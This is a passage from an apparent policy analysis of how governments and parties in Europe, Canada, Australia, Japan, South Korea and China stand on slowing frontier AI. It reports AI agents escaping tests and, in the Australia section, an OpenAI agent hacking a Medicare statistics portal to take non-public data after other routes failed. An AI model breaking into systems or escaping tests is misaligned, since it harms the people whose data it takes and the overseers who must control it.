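Von der Leyen gave her State of the Union speech on 16 September, four days after Amodei published his essay. She warned that new models would "allow hacking on a level we never thought possible", and mentioned agents that had escaped from tests. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) quotes her saying that the heads of the most advanced companies had told the EU it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models". She added, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

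The European Commission president borrowed Amodei's phrase "pace the frontier", which stops short of a pause, although Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) described her position as support for one. The relevant item in *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the European Commission's list of her promises, is a meeting with the main companies about how Europe can "support ongoing industry efforts". She also promised to work with Canada, Britain and others on testing models and warning of dangers early. She proposed no new law and gave no date for the meeting.

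Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, was unhappy to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". She has a point, since von der Leyen offered the companies' own opinion as a main reason to act. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed von der Leyen's directness about the risks, but told Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, that the EU still lacked "clear red lines" and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. He also thought the EU had no credible answer to what it would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control. The Commission can order such a model off the European market, but its developer could keep using it elsewhere.

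A slowdown would harm Europe less than America. In the same speech, von der Leyen said that Europeans "do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to gain the most value from it. A year earlier, she had called European AI essential to the continent's independence. She now emphasizes using AI in hospitals, factories and farming more than she did then, and much of that use could continue with existing models.

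National leaders still want European models. At a meeting in Dublin on 13 November, their first in-depth discussion of AI, they heard from Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who did some of the research behind modern AI. The leaders discussed how to develop competitive models and depend less on foreign suppliers, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). Von der Leyen said that Europe needed at least €500 billion in investment for "tech sovereignty". The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reported that the EU is raising about €30 billion of public and private money for seven large computing centres.

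While Europe is behind, it can support pacing in America and try to catch up at the same time. If American companies slowed down and Mistral did not, the gap would shrink, just as Johnson fears it would with China. But if Mistral reached the frontier, a slowdown that exempted it would no longer make anyone safer. Neither von der Leyen nor António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, has said whether a European company would have to slow down too.

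The leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027. In a video message on 3 December, von der Leyen called for clear rules and human control, but spoke mostly about using AI in every region and industry, according to Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* (2026). The evidence that she supports pacing therefore comes mainly from the September speech.

### What the groups want

On 22 October MEPs debated how to govern AI internationally. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, quotes members of four groups, none of whom asked for a pause or a ban on superintelligence. None were group leaders, so their statements are only moderate evidence of what their groups want.

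Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, rejected self-policing and wanted a global forum with America and China. The Socialists published his argument on their website, so it comes closest to a group position. McNamara also wanted to talk to China and to "sometimes allies in the United States".

The German Green Sergey Lagodinsky went furthest, asking for "a strategic AI restraint treaty, like we used to create for arms control", that would bind both America and China. He did not say what it should restrain, but arms control treaties often cap the number of weapons, so a similar treaty could limit the pace of AI development or even pause it. Another German Green, Alexandra Geese, said that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", referring to Amodei's essay.

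Members of the EPP disagreed. Kokalari accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" for wanting more regulation while European developers were falling behind. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wanted international inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and compulsory tests before AI systems go on sale. The two positions could be compatible if a few frontier models faced strict tests and everyone else had lighter rules. But Europe's best developers hope to build frontier models too, and the conflict would return if they succeeded, because the strict tests would then apply to them.

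MEPs who want a treaty like the one on nuclear non-proliferation have a similar problem. The nuclear treaty let five countries keep their weapons while the others promised not to acquire any. An AI treaty that froze today's positions would leave the frontier to America and China. In the same November resolution, MEPs demanded "strategic autonomy" in AI, which would be hard to achieve if Europeans also promised not to catch up.

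Members of the European Parliament also argued about liability. The Commission had withdrawn a proposed directive to help people claim compensation when AI harms them. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped to negotiate the AI Act, pointed out that a fine under the act punishes the company but does not compensate the victim. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked why AI companies should escape the liability that the maker of an exploding phone charger would face. The Commission's Jozef Síkela replied that it had supported the directive, but that national governments were reluctant. EU laws need the approval of those governments as well as a majority in the Parliament.

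Soares quotes nobody from The Left or the three groups to the right of the EPP, and their positions on pacing are unclear. Opposition to the AI Act would not show where they stand, because a nationalist might want to repeal European rules, as Reform UK does in Britain, and still fear a superintelligence that an American company controls.

### France

Macron's government tried to keep most of the rules for frontier developers out of the AI Act. In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models (an older name for general-purpose models) follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Macron argued soon afterwards that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce or invent. France also had a company to protect, Mistral, which was only months old. Cédric O, Macron's former minister for digital affairs,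 was one of its shareholders and advisers.

The push mostly failed because Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding duties, which the final law included. One of the two lead negotiators, the Romanian Dragoș Tudorache, belonged to Renew, the same group as Macron's party. His disagreement with the French government suggests that having a national AI company can matter more to a politician than ideology does.

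Macron has kept to his view that the AI Act would hold Europe back. At the Paris summit in February 2025, where Vance attacked European regulation, Macron promised simpler rules and announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. His government later backed the digital omnibus. It is too early to say whether he was right. Mistral is still in business after its first year of duties under the act, but the Commission could not penalize companies for breaching them until August 2026.

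France elects a new president in April 2027, and Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term. It is much less clear what his main opponents would do about the pace of frontier AI. The Socialists belong to the European group that rejects self-policing, but they might be less strict with Mistral than their Maltese colleague was with American companies. France Unbowed and the National Rally sit in groups at opposite ends of the European Parliament.

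Candidates from any of these parties could appeal to "sovereignty" and mean different policies. They might want public money for Mistral, which would speed up French development, or limits on American models in France, which would do little to slow the companies that make them. A National Rally president could also resist the AI Act because it comes from Brussels. It would be more useful to ask candidates whether Mistral should have to slow down if OpenAI does.

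### Germany

The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats have governed Germany together since May 2025. In their coalition agreement, they promised to apply the AI Act with little bureaucracy and to bring at least one of the EU's large AI computing centres to Germany. Their government also backed the digital omnibus. The coalition favours binding rules but wants them as light as possible.

Individual Christian Democrats want tighter controls on AI than their party does. Voss asked for international inspectors, and von der Leyen backed pacing its development. But von der Leyen speaks for the Commission and no longer answers to German voters, while Chancellor Friedrich Merz has to answer to German industry. The Social Democrats have a similar conflict, because their European group wants stricter rules on liability and on the use of personal data for training, but in Berlin they govern with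 a party that puts competitiveness first.

The German Greens show how much being in government can affect a party's position. Robert Habeck, one of their best-known politicians, was vice-chancellor and economy minister in November 2023, when Germany joined the French push to spare foundation models. The Greens have been in opposition since 2025 and no longer have ministers looking after German AI companies. In October, two of their MEPs were among the industry's strongest critics. The Hugging Face breach may also have changed their minds. Lagodinsky cited AI agents escaping from tests as a reason for stronger safeguards, and nothing like that had happened in 2023.

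The positions of The Left and the AfD on pacing are unclear. The AfD wants to return many powers from the EU to national governments, which gives it a reason to oppose the AI Act whatever it thinks of superintelligence. If it succeeded, Germany would have to decide for itself whether to test frontier models, and German officials would have far less power over an American company than the Commission, which regulates a market of 27 countries.

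## Where do parties in Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea stand?

South Korea has had a binding law on large AI models since January 2026, and Australia's Labor government plans to introduce one in 2027. Canada let its AI bill lapse, and Japan passed a law without penalties. None of the four governments has proposed slowing frontier development. Like Britain, they would mostly regulate foreign companies.

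### Canada

In June 2022 Canada's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of a larger privacy bill. Companies would have had to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, and a minister could have ordered them to stop using one that created a serious risk of imminent harm. Both Conservative and New Democratic MPs criticised the bill for leaving most of the details to later regulations. It died in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session, and his successor, Mark Carney, has not brought it back.

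Carney appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who has talked mostly about getting Canadians to use the technology. In an interview, he called AI foundational and argued that Canada needs its own digital services (Nichols, 2026, *Q&A*). After Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over safety fears that September, Solomon said such warnings weren't new and that the dangers had both regulatory and technical solutions (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears*). When asked a week later whether AI threatens humanity's existence, he said "We take all the risks seriously," without answering directly (CityNews, 2026, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*).

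Solomon's regulatory solution is a Digital Safety Commission, which would oversee privacy and social media. He promised "billions of dollars in fines", but BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* gives the maximum as $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, so a company would need over $33 billion in annual revenue before a single fine could reach $1 billion. The commission's remit is also wrong for frontier AI, because a company could train a very dangerous model without breaking any rule about privacy or social media.

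Carney wants an international "technology stability board" for frontier models, named after the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. Solomon said the new board would evaluate models before release to check that they work as intended, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The Financial Stability Board can only make recommendations, which its members may ignore. A board with the same powers could report that a model had failed its tests but could not keep it off the market. In late September nobody had yet launched the new board, and Trump was telling the United Nations that he opposed regulation.

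Canada and Germany will fund research into a technical solution, investing up to $300 million in LawZero, a nonprofit run by the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. He wants to build a new kind of AI that is trustworthy from the start. Asked whether Canada was leading on AI safety, Solomon pointed to its $150 million share and to proposed rules for chatbots, according to Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says*. If Bengio succeeds, companies might be able to build powerful AI safely without slowing down, but Canada has no law that would require them to choose his design over a riskier one.

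The Conservatives and New Democrats have not taken a clear position on the pace of frontier AI development. Their complaints about AIDA are weak evidence of one, since an MP who disliked a vague bill might have wanted a stricter bill or none at all.

### Australia before the breach became known

Labor changed its position on AI regulation twice before September 2026, when it learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website. In September 2024 Ed Husic, then the industry minister, proposed compulsory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. "Australians want stronger protections on AI," he said in a statement (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). The government dropped the proposal in its National AI Plan in December 2025, by which time Husic was no longer a minister. It chose to rely on existing laws, such as those on online safety, and to set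 up an AI Safety Institute.

The Coalition, the main opposition alliance of the conservative Liberal and National parties, attacked the plan for different reasons. O'Brien, Hawke and Kennedy (2025) called it "written by unions, for unions" in *TIM AYRES’ EARLY CHRISTMAS PRESENT FOR THE UNIONS*, objecting mainly that unions would gain a larger role in workplaces.

In May 2026 Australia's assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, was still defending the decision not to put AI under a single regulator. He said in a speech that AI would be part of "every single part of our economy", according to MLex's summary, *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026).

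On 15 July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would legislate compulsory AI standards. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* described this as a reversal of the government's earlier direction. But *AI in Australia's interests*, the release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, was mainly about data centres and copyright. Large data centres would have to pay for their own new power supply, and companies could not train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control. The ministers mentioned safety only briefly, and promised faster approvals for companies that met the standards.

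### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June, Australian time, OpenAI had an agent researching medical spending, using an internal model without the usual safeguards of a public one. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed these events from documents that the government tabled in parliament after a request from Senator Fatima Payman.

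Albanese acknowledged that the direct harm was minor. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The company had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Officials took almost 36 hours to notice the email and nine days to inform the prime minister's office. Albanese told the public a few days later.

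A rule requiring companies to report incidents within 72 hours of discovering them would have made OpenAI send its email nearly four weeks earlier. As with Hugging Face, the rule would not have helped OpenAI notice the breach, which it apparently took up to eight weeks to do.

### What Australian parties asked for afterwards

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, chaired by Labor's Jo Briskey, OpenAI admitted that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company would support a law requiring companies to report such incidents.

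The committee, which includes Labor and Coalition members, wrote to Albanese six days later. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee asked the government to put independent experts inside leading AI companies, much as Amodei had proposed in September. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. A company could easily avoid this condition by training its models elsewhere.

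Labor's plan of 10 November would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- let independent evaluators test their models;
- report incidents rapidly;
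- publish their safety and security frameworks;
- adapt as standards change.

A new regulator would enforce these duties, and the AI Safety Institute would provide technical knowledge. Officials were also considering making it a criminal offence for a company not to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government has not said which models count as frontier AI, how large the fines would be or what "rapidly" means. The Australian Computer Society asked where the regulator would find enough people who can test these models.

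None of this would limit how fast companies develop AI. Labor wants more frontier training in Australia because it thinks this would give officials more access to the companies and influence over them. In September Albanese urged the United States and China to agree on a pact like the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, with rules to keep humans in control, according to Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards*. He has not asked for the pact to limit the pace of development.

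The Coalition's leaders have not made clear whether they would vote for Labor's plan. Jonno Duniam, the Liberal senator who co-chairs the committee, supported its recommendations, but when he presented them he emphasised paying copyright holders. Michael McCormack, a National MP with three data centres planned in his home town, had earlier wanted to "pause to consider" data centres' use of water and power.

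In August, the Australian Greens were calling for an immediate moratorium on AI data centres on their campaign page, *Moratorium on AI Data Centres Now* (2026). After the breach became public, Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young, who heads a separate Senate inquiry, called Altman and Amodei to appear before it (AsiaOne, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026).

The strictest bill came from Andrew Gee, an independent from rural New South Wales. The Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check* (2026) reported that the bill would require shutdown mechanisms for some advanced systems and halt new AI data centres until parliament had passed safeguards and expressly ended the halt. It combines the main ideas of two bills in the American Congress, Lieu's kill switch and Sanders's moratorium. Dai Le, the independent who seconded Gee, said she did not want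 to stop the technology. Another independent, Kate Chaney, asked the police in October about prosecuting OpenAI. They replied that nobody had formally reported a crime and they had not opened an investigation.

### Did the breach change their minds?

Labor's position on frontier AI changed between July and November. In July, Charlton said that AI safety would be the job of "every relevant agency and regulator", according to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026). In November, the government proposed a dedicated regulator. The breach probably explains much of this change, since the new duties to report incidents and submit to independent tests match officials' complaints about OpenAI. Charlton says that the incident confirmed priorities the government already had, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.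 His account fits the decision to legislate, which came before the breach, but not the proposal for a dedicated regulator.

Canada's government heard the same warnings from Amodei and Coxon as Australia's did, and both countries joined a statement on 21 September that AI must remain under human control. But Canada had no breach of its own to explain, and it has not proposed comparable duties for frontier developers. The two countries are only roughly comparable, because Labor had promised a law in July and Canada's Liberals had not. Albanese also said the American midterms showed that AI companies need public support.

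There is less evidence that the breach changed anyone else's position. Gee introduced his bill on 7 September, before the public knew about the Medicare breach, and the Greens had already asked for their moratorium. The breach had a more visible effect on the governing party, which had to answer for the breached website, than on the parties that were already worried. A vote on Labor's bill in 2027 will show whether the breach changed the Coalition's position.

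### Japan

Japan's parliament passed a law to promote AI in May 2025. The government can investigate harmful uses and give companies guidance, but it cannot fine companies that ignore the guidance. The governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) chose this approach mainly because it thought that Japan was falling behind in developing and using AI, and that existing laws, including the criminal code, already covered serious misuse.

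The second reason works well for a person who uses AI to commit fraud, but less well when an agent does something its developer never asked for. Australia has laws against hacking too, yet Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reported that it was unclear whether the Medicare breach had broken any law.

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi of the LDP, sees AI as a way to speed up growth. On 1 October she told ministers to write a plan by the end of the year for spreading its use, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Compile Action Plan for Spreading AI Use*. In November a government council began discussing which regulations hold back AI and self-driving vehicles, and it hopes to recommend reforms around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*.

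The LDP does not expect Japan to lead in frontier AI. Masaaki Taira, who helped write the party's AI white paper of May 2026, said in Nippon.com's *Япония переходит к активной киберзащите* (2026) that Japanese companies would find it extremely hard to compete with large models such as Google's Gemini. He wants to concentrate on models for robots, drones and specialised fields such as medicine.

Taira worries about Japan's dependence on American AI. He said importing countries could manage for some months if war cut off oil from the Persian Gulf, but Japan would lose an Anthropic model at once if Washington ordered the company to switch it off. An American slowdown would hurt Japan somewhat, since its companies use American models, but it would also give Japan time to develop alternatives. The LDP has not called for such a slowdown.

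Takaichi accepts that frontier AI is dangerous. At an online meeting organised by France on 9 November, she named cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks and called for more international cooperation, according to UA.News' *Japan's Takaichi calls for international AI cooperation*. But Japan refused to sign the closing document, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*. Her chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said that nobody should prejudge a particular approach at this stage, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. His explanation is too vague to show which commitment Japan objected to. Takaichi still wants to share information about risks with other countries and to host an AI summit.

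Japan's opposition parties have not offered a clear alternative. The Constitutional Democrats, the largest of them in 2025, voted for the promotion law, while the Communists opposed it because they thought it did too little to protect people's rights. Most of the Constitutional Democrats' lower-house members have since joined the Centrist Reform Alliance, whose position on the pace of AI development is unclear.

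Team Mirai, a small Japanese party led by the AI engineer Takahiro Anno, has thought more about AI than most parties. In July, Anno said that AI could change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did and that the change was only beginning, according to News On Japan's *AI Will Change the Way Countries Are Run, Says Mirai Leader*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a similar view of AI's importance and wants to slow its development, but Anno talked about how government and policymaking would have to adapt.

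### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, with three abstentions. The two main parties both supported it, though they agreed on little else at the time. The Assembly had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol twelve days earlier. The law took effect on 22 January 2026.

The strictest safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold California uses. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and must be able to monitor and respond to accidents. Few models meet that threshold, and officials knew of no Korean model that did when the law took effect.

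South Korea's penalties are very small. A developer that neglects its safety duties is first ordered to correct the problem, and officials can fine it only if it disobeys. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, roughly a fiftieth of the maximum in California. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, until January 2027 or later. The fine would be negligible for a frontier developer, though it might still obey an order to protect its reputation or its relations with the government.

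South Korea's Democratic Party now governs, and the conservative People Power Party is the main opposition. Their first changes to the AI Basic Act were mostly meant to spread the use of AI. Since 21 July, public bodies have had to give AI products priority when they consider what to buy, and people who struggle to use AI can get help, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026).

Members of the Assembly introduced nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, which are described by 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. They don't divide neatly by party:

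- Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety.
- Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do, and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.
- Members of both parties would relax or clarify the rules for labelling AI-generated content.
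- Jeon Jong-deok of the left-wing Progressive Party would extend the law to AI that assigns work or manages employees.

The bill closest to frontier safety therefore comes from the conservative opposition. But Kim Sung-won's bill had only ten sponsors including him, the minimum for introducing a bill, so it is weak evidence of what his party wants. Kim Hyun introduced the bill on agents on 25 June, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the Medicare or Hugging Face breaches, so at least some legislators can anticipate a problem before an incident reveals it.

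| | Canada | Australia | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing party | Liberals | Labor | Liberal Democrats | Democratic Party |
| Law on frontier AI | None; AIDA lapsed in January 2025 | None yet; bill due in 2027 | Promotion law of 2025, without fines | Safety duties above 10^26 operations, with small fines |
| What the government wants next | International testing of models | A regulator, independent tests and incident reports | Wider use of AI and voluntary cooperation on risks | Support for industry; no single plan for frontier models |
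| Main opposition | Conservatives: unclear | Coalition: committee members want independent checks; leaders unclear | Centrist Reform Alliance: unclear | People Power Party: backed the law; some members want controls on high-risk models |
| Support for pacing, a pause or a ban | None known | None known, but the Greens and Andrew Gee want a data centre moratorium | None known | None known |

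## What does the Chinese Communist Party say about the pace of AI?

The Chinese Communist Party wants AI in use across almost the whole economy by 2030, running as far as possible on Chinese technology. Xi Jinping, who leads the Party and the state, says AI must stay under human control, but he has not proposed slowing its development. On the six-stance scale, China combines acceleration with binding rules for services companies offer to the public.

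### Reading a one-party state

No opposition party in China can publish a rival AI policy, and the Chinese Communist Party's leaders don't publish votes that might reveal a split. Outsiders have to infer the Party's position from official texts, some of which are better evidence than others.

About every six weeks the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior officials, holds a study session on one subject. An expert gives a lecture, the members discuss it, and Xi makes a speech. The analyst Paul Triolo explains in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, that Xi uses these sessions to tell industry and the bureaucracy what he wants. But the public sees only an official summary, which leaves out any disagreement. The English version may leave out more, as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) noted after the first session on AI. After the 2025 session, the research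 firm Trivium China (2025) expected some local officials to overreact and blindly back AI companies in their area, so a city's spending is poor evidence of what the Politburo intended.

The State Council, China's cabinet, turns the Party's priorities into plans, and ministries and provinces then set their own targets. A plan shows what officials are supposed to achieve but often lists many goals without ranking them. Regulations are better evidence of what the government will enforce, because companies have to obey them. Foreign ministry spokespeople mostly answer journalists' questions, and their remarks reveal more about diplomacy than about domestic policy.

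### What Xi told the Politburo

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025. According to the official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi wanted China to "win superiority in the field of AI". He called for China to make breakthroughs in basic theory and to master advanced chips and the software that AI runs on. He also told officials to be "strongly oriented toward applications".

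Xi said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". He asked for faster work on laws, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, wrote in the DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders had never before called AI's risks unprecedented. They also found it unusual for such a summary to give safety a whole paragraph.

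But Xi did not say which risks he meant. He wanted AI to be "controllable", which could mean that a model should not escape human control or that it should not say things the Party forbids. Chinese leaders had already used the word at the 2018 session, when no model could escape, so Xi's use of it in 2025 is weak evidence that he was worried about rogue AI.

Helen Toner of Georgetown University noticed that the summary did not mention large language models, superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specialised in computer vision, which was not the fastest-advancing field of AI.

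### The AI Plus plan

In August 2025 the State Council (2025) published its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through six areas: science, industry, consumption, people's wellbeing, government and international cooperation. The plan's targets are for the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to become an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

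The plan does not explain whether these are percentages of people, companies or devices. Its examples of smart devices include phones, cars and home appliances, so China could probably get close to the targets without making its best models more capable. The government's later manufacturing plan has a similar emphasis. According to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, officials will select 1,000 companies as benchmarks and want factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models.

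Parts of AI Plus would also help frontier AI companies. The State Council supports more efficient training, new model designs and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. The South China Morning Post noted that the plan stops short of pursuing AGI but thought this interest in basic capabilities suggested wider ambitions. The State Council also encourages companies to release open-source models, which nobody could recall if AI development were later slowed.

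The State Council lists opaque models, false answers and bias as safety risks, but does not mention losing control of AI. Its plan therefore aims for wide use rather than superintelligence, though a government that wanted superintelligence for military reasons might not announce it.

### Binding rules and voluntary guidance

Chinese officials have since become more specific about the dangers. In version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a national standards committee lists recursive self-improvement, models that deceive their evaluators, and models that break out of tests. It asks developers to check safety during training. But Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the framework is only guidance (*Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*).

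The binding rules apply when a company offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Some companies must pass a security assessment and register with regulators before launch. Afterwards they must control content, protect users and label AI output. Regulators can also inspect the algorithms and training data.

These rules are stricter than anything in American federal law, but like the EU's AI Act, they mostly do not cover models that a company uses only to build its next model. Once a company launched a product, regulators could examine how it had trained its models, but the research would be finished by then. Amodei has proposed giving an independent evaluator continuing access to a company during training, and Chinese law does not provide for that either.

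The Chinese government wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, a position it set out in AI Plus and in its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation that month. Xi calls AI an "international public good" and promises to help poorer countries use it. None of these proposals would limit how capable a model may become.

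### Beijing's answer to the calls for a slowdown

In his September essay, Amodei asked for cooperation with China on pacing, but also for measures against it. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world.

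On 13 September an editorial in the *Global Times*, a state-run Party newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. The next day Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) also described an essay by Chen Yixin, a senior security official, who accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold back other countries' innovation. Chen warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political system and critical infrastructure.

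Guo made the charge of fearmongering in reply to a question about Amodei's essay as a whole. TechRadar presented it as Beijing's response to slowing down, but it fits the essay's passages about a Chinese threat at least as well. Guo did not say whether AI was advancing too fast. A Chinese official could agree with pacing AI and still reject a plan under which China slows down while the United States keeps its lead and its best chips. Guo's reply is good evidence that Beijing opposes those terms, but it gives little indication of what Beijing would accept.

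### Two accounts of one dialogue

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed after Trump took office, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Americans wanted to manage specific risks, while China also saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once did.

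Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, thought that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. Quartz (2026) reported in July that China wanted technical talks, not political ones, and was still deciding which ministries to send. Bessent met the Chinese team in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington.

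Both governments announced the results at the end of that visit, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements. Both statements describe a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue" and put the next exchange "in November 2026". The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement did not use it.

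The governments differ more about what the dialogue is for. Bessent said it might cover uncontrollable agents and stop terrorists from getting cyber or biological weapons. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance and again asked for the United Nations to have the central role. Trump has rejected global regulation of AI, so the United States is unlikely to agree to that.

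By early December the dialogue had produced few results that outsiders could check. In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said the two sides were still setting up the incident channel. He expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump said afterwards that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). His tone was milder than in September, but he did not describe any such rules.

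The most concrete result is an agreement on military AI, which Bessent described in two ways in an interview on 20 November. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, but also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second, narrower version could let a commander approve an attack and leave AI to choose the targets. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included the agreement, so nobody can confirm which version the leaders meant.

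Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Bessent told CNBC that America "must stay ahead" and that the military agreement would not change the competition between the two countries (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

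### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Specialists interpret the same evidence differently. Triolo thinks Chinese leaders see falling behind in AI as an existential threat, because they believe the United States wants AGI in order to gain a decisive advantage over them. He summed up the 2025 session as "game on for AI supremacy". Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thinks the Party tacitly supports AGI, provided it is useful and has basic safeguards.

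Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thinks instead that China expects to win through adoption. She points out that after ChatGPT appeared, the government worked to make computing power and data available across the country rather than put key resources behind a few chosen AGI companies. Others believe that China would also cooperate on safety. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

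| Fact | If China is racing for superintelligence | If China puts deployment first and would discuss limits |
|---|---|---|
| Xi wants "superiority" and Chinese chips | Expected | Also fits, if he means superiority in industry |
| AI Plus has targets for use but none for model capability | Hard to explain, unless the real goal is secret | Expected |
| The state supports very large computing clusters | Expected | Partly explained, since widespread use also takes computing power |
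| Beijing delayed purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips for months | Hard to explain if the race will end soon | Expected, if independence matters more than speed |
| Official guidance lists self-improvement and escape from tests | Possible, since a racer can also fear accidents | Expected |
| Binding rules mostly miss models used inside companies | Expected | Hard to explain if officials take their own guidance seriously |
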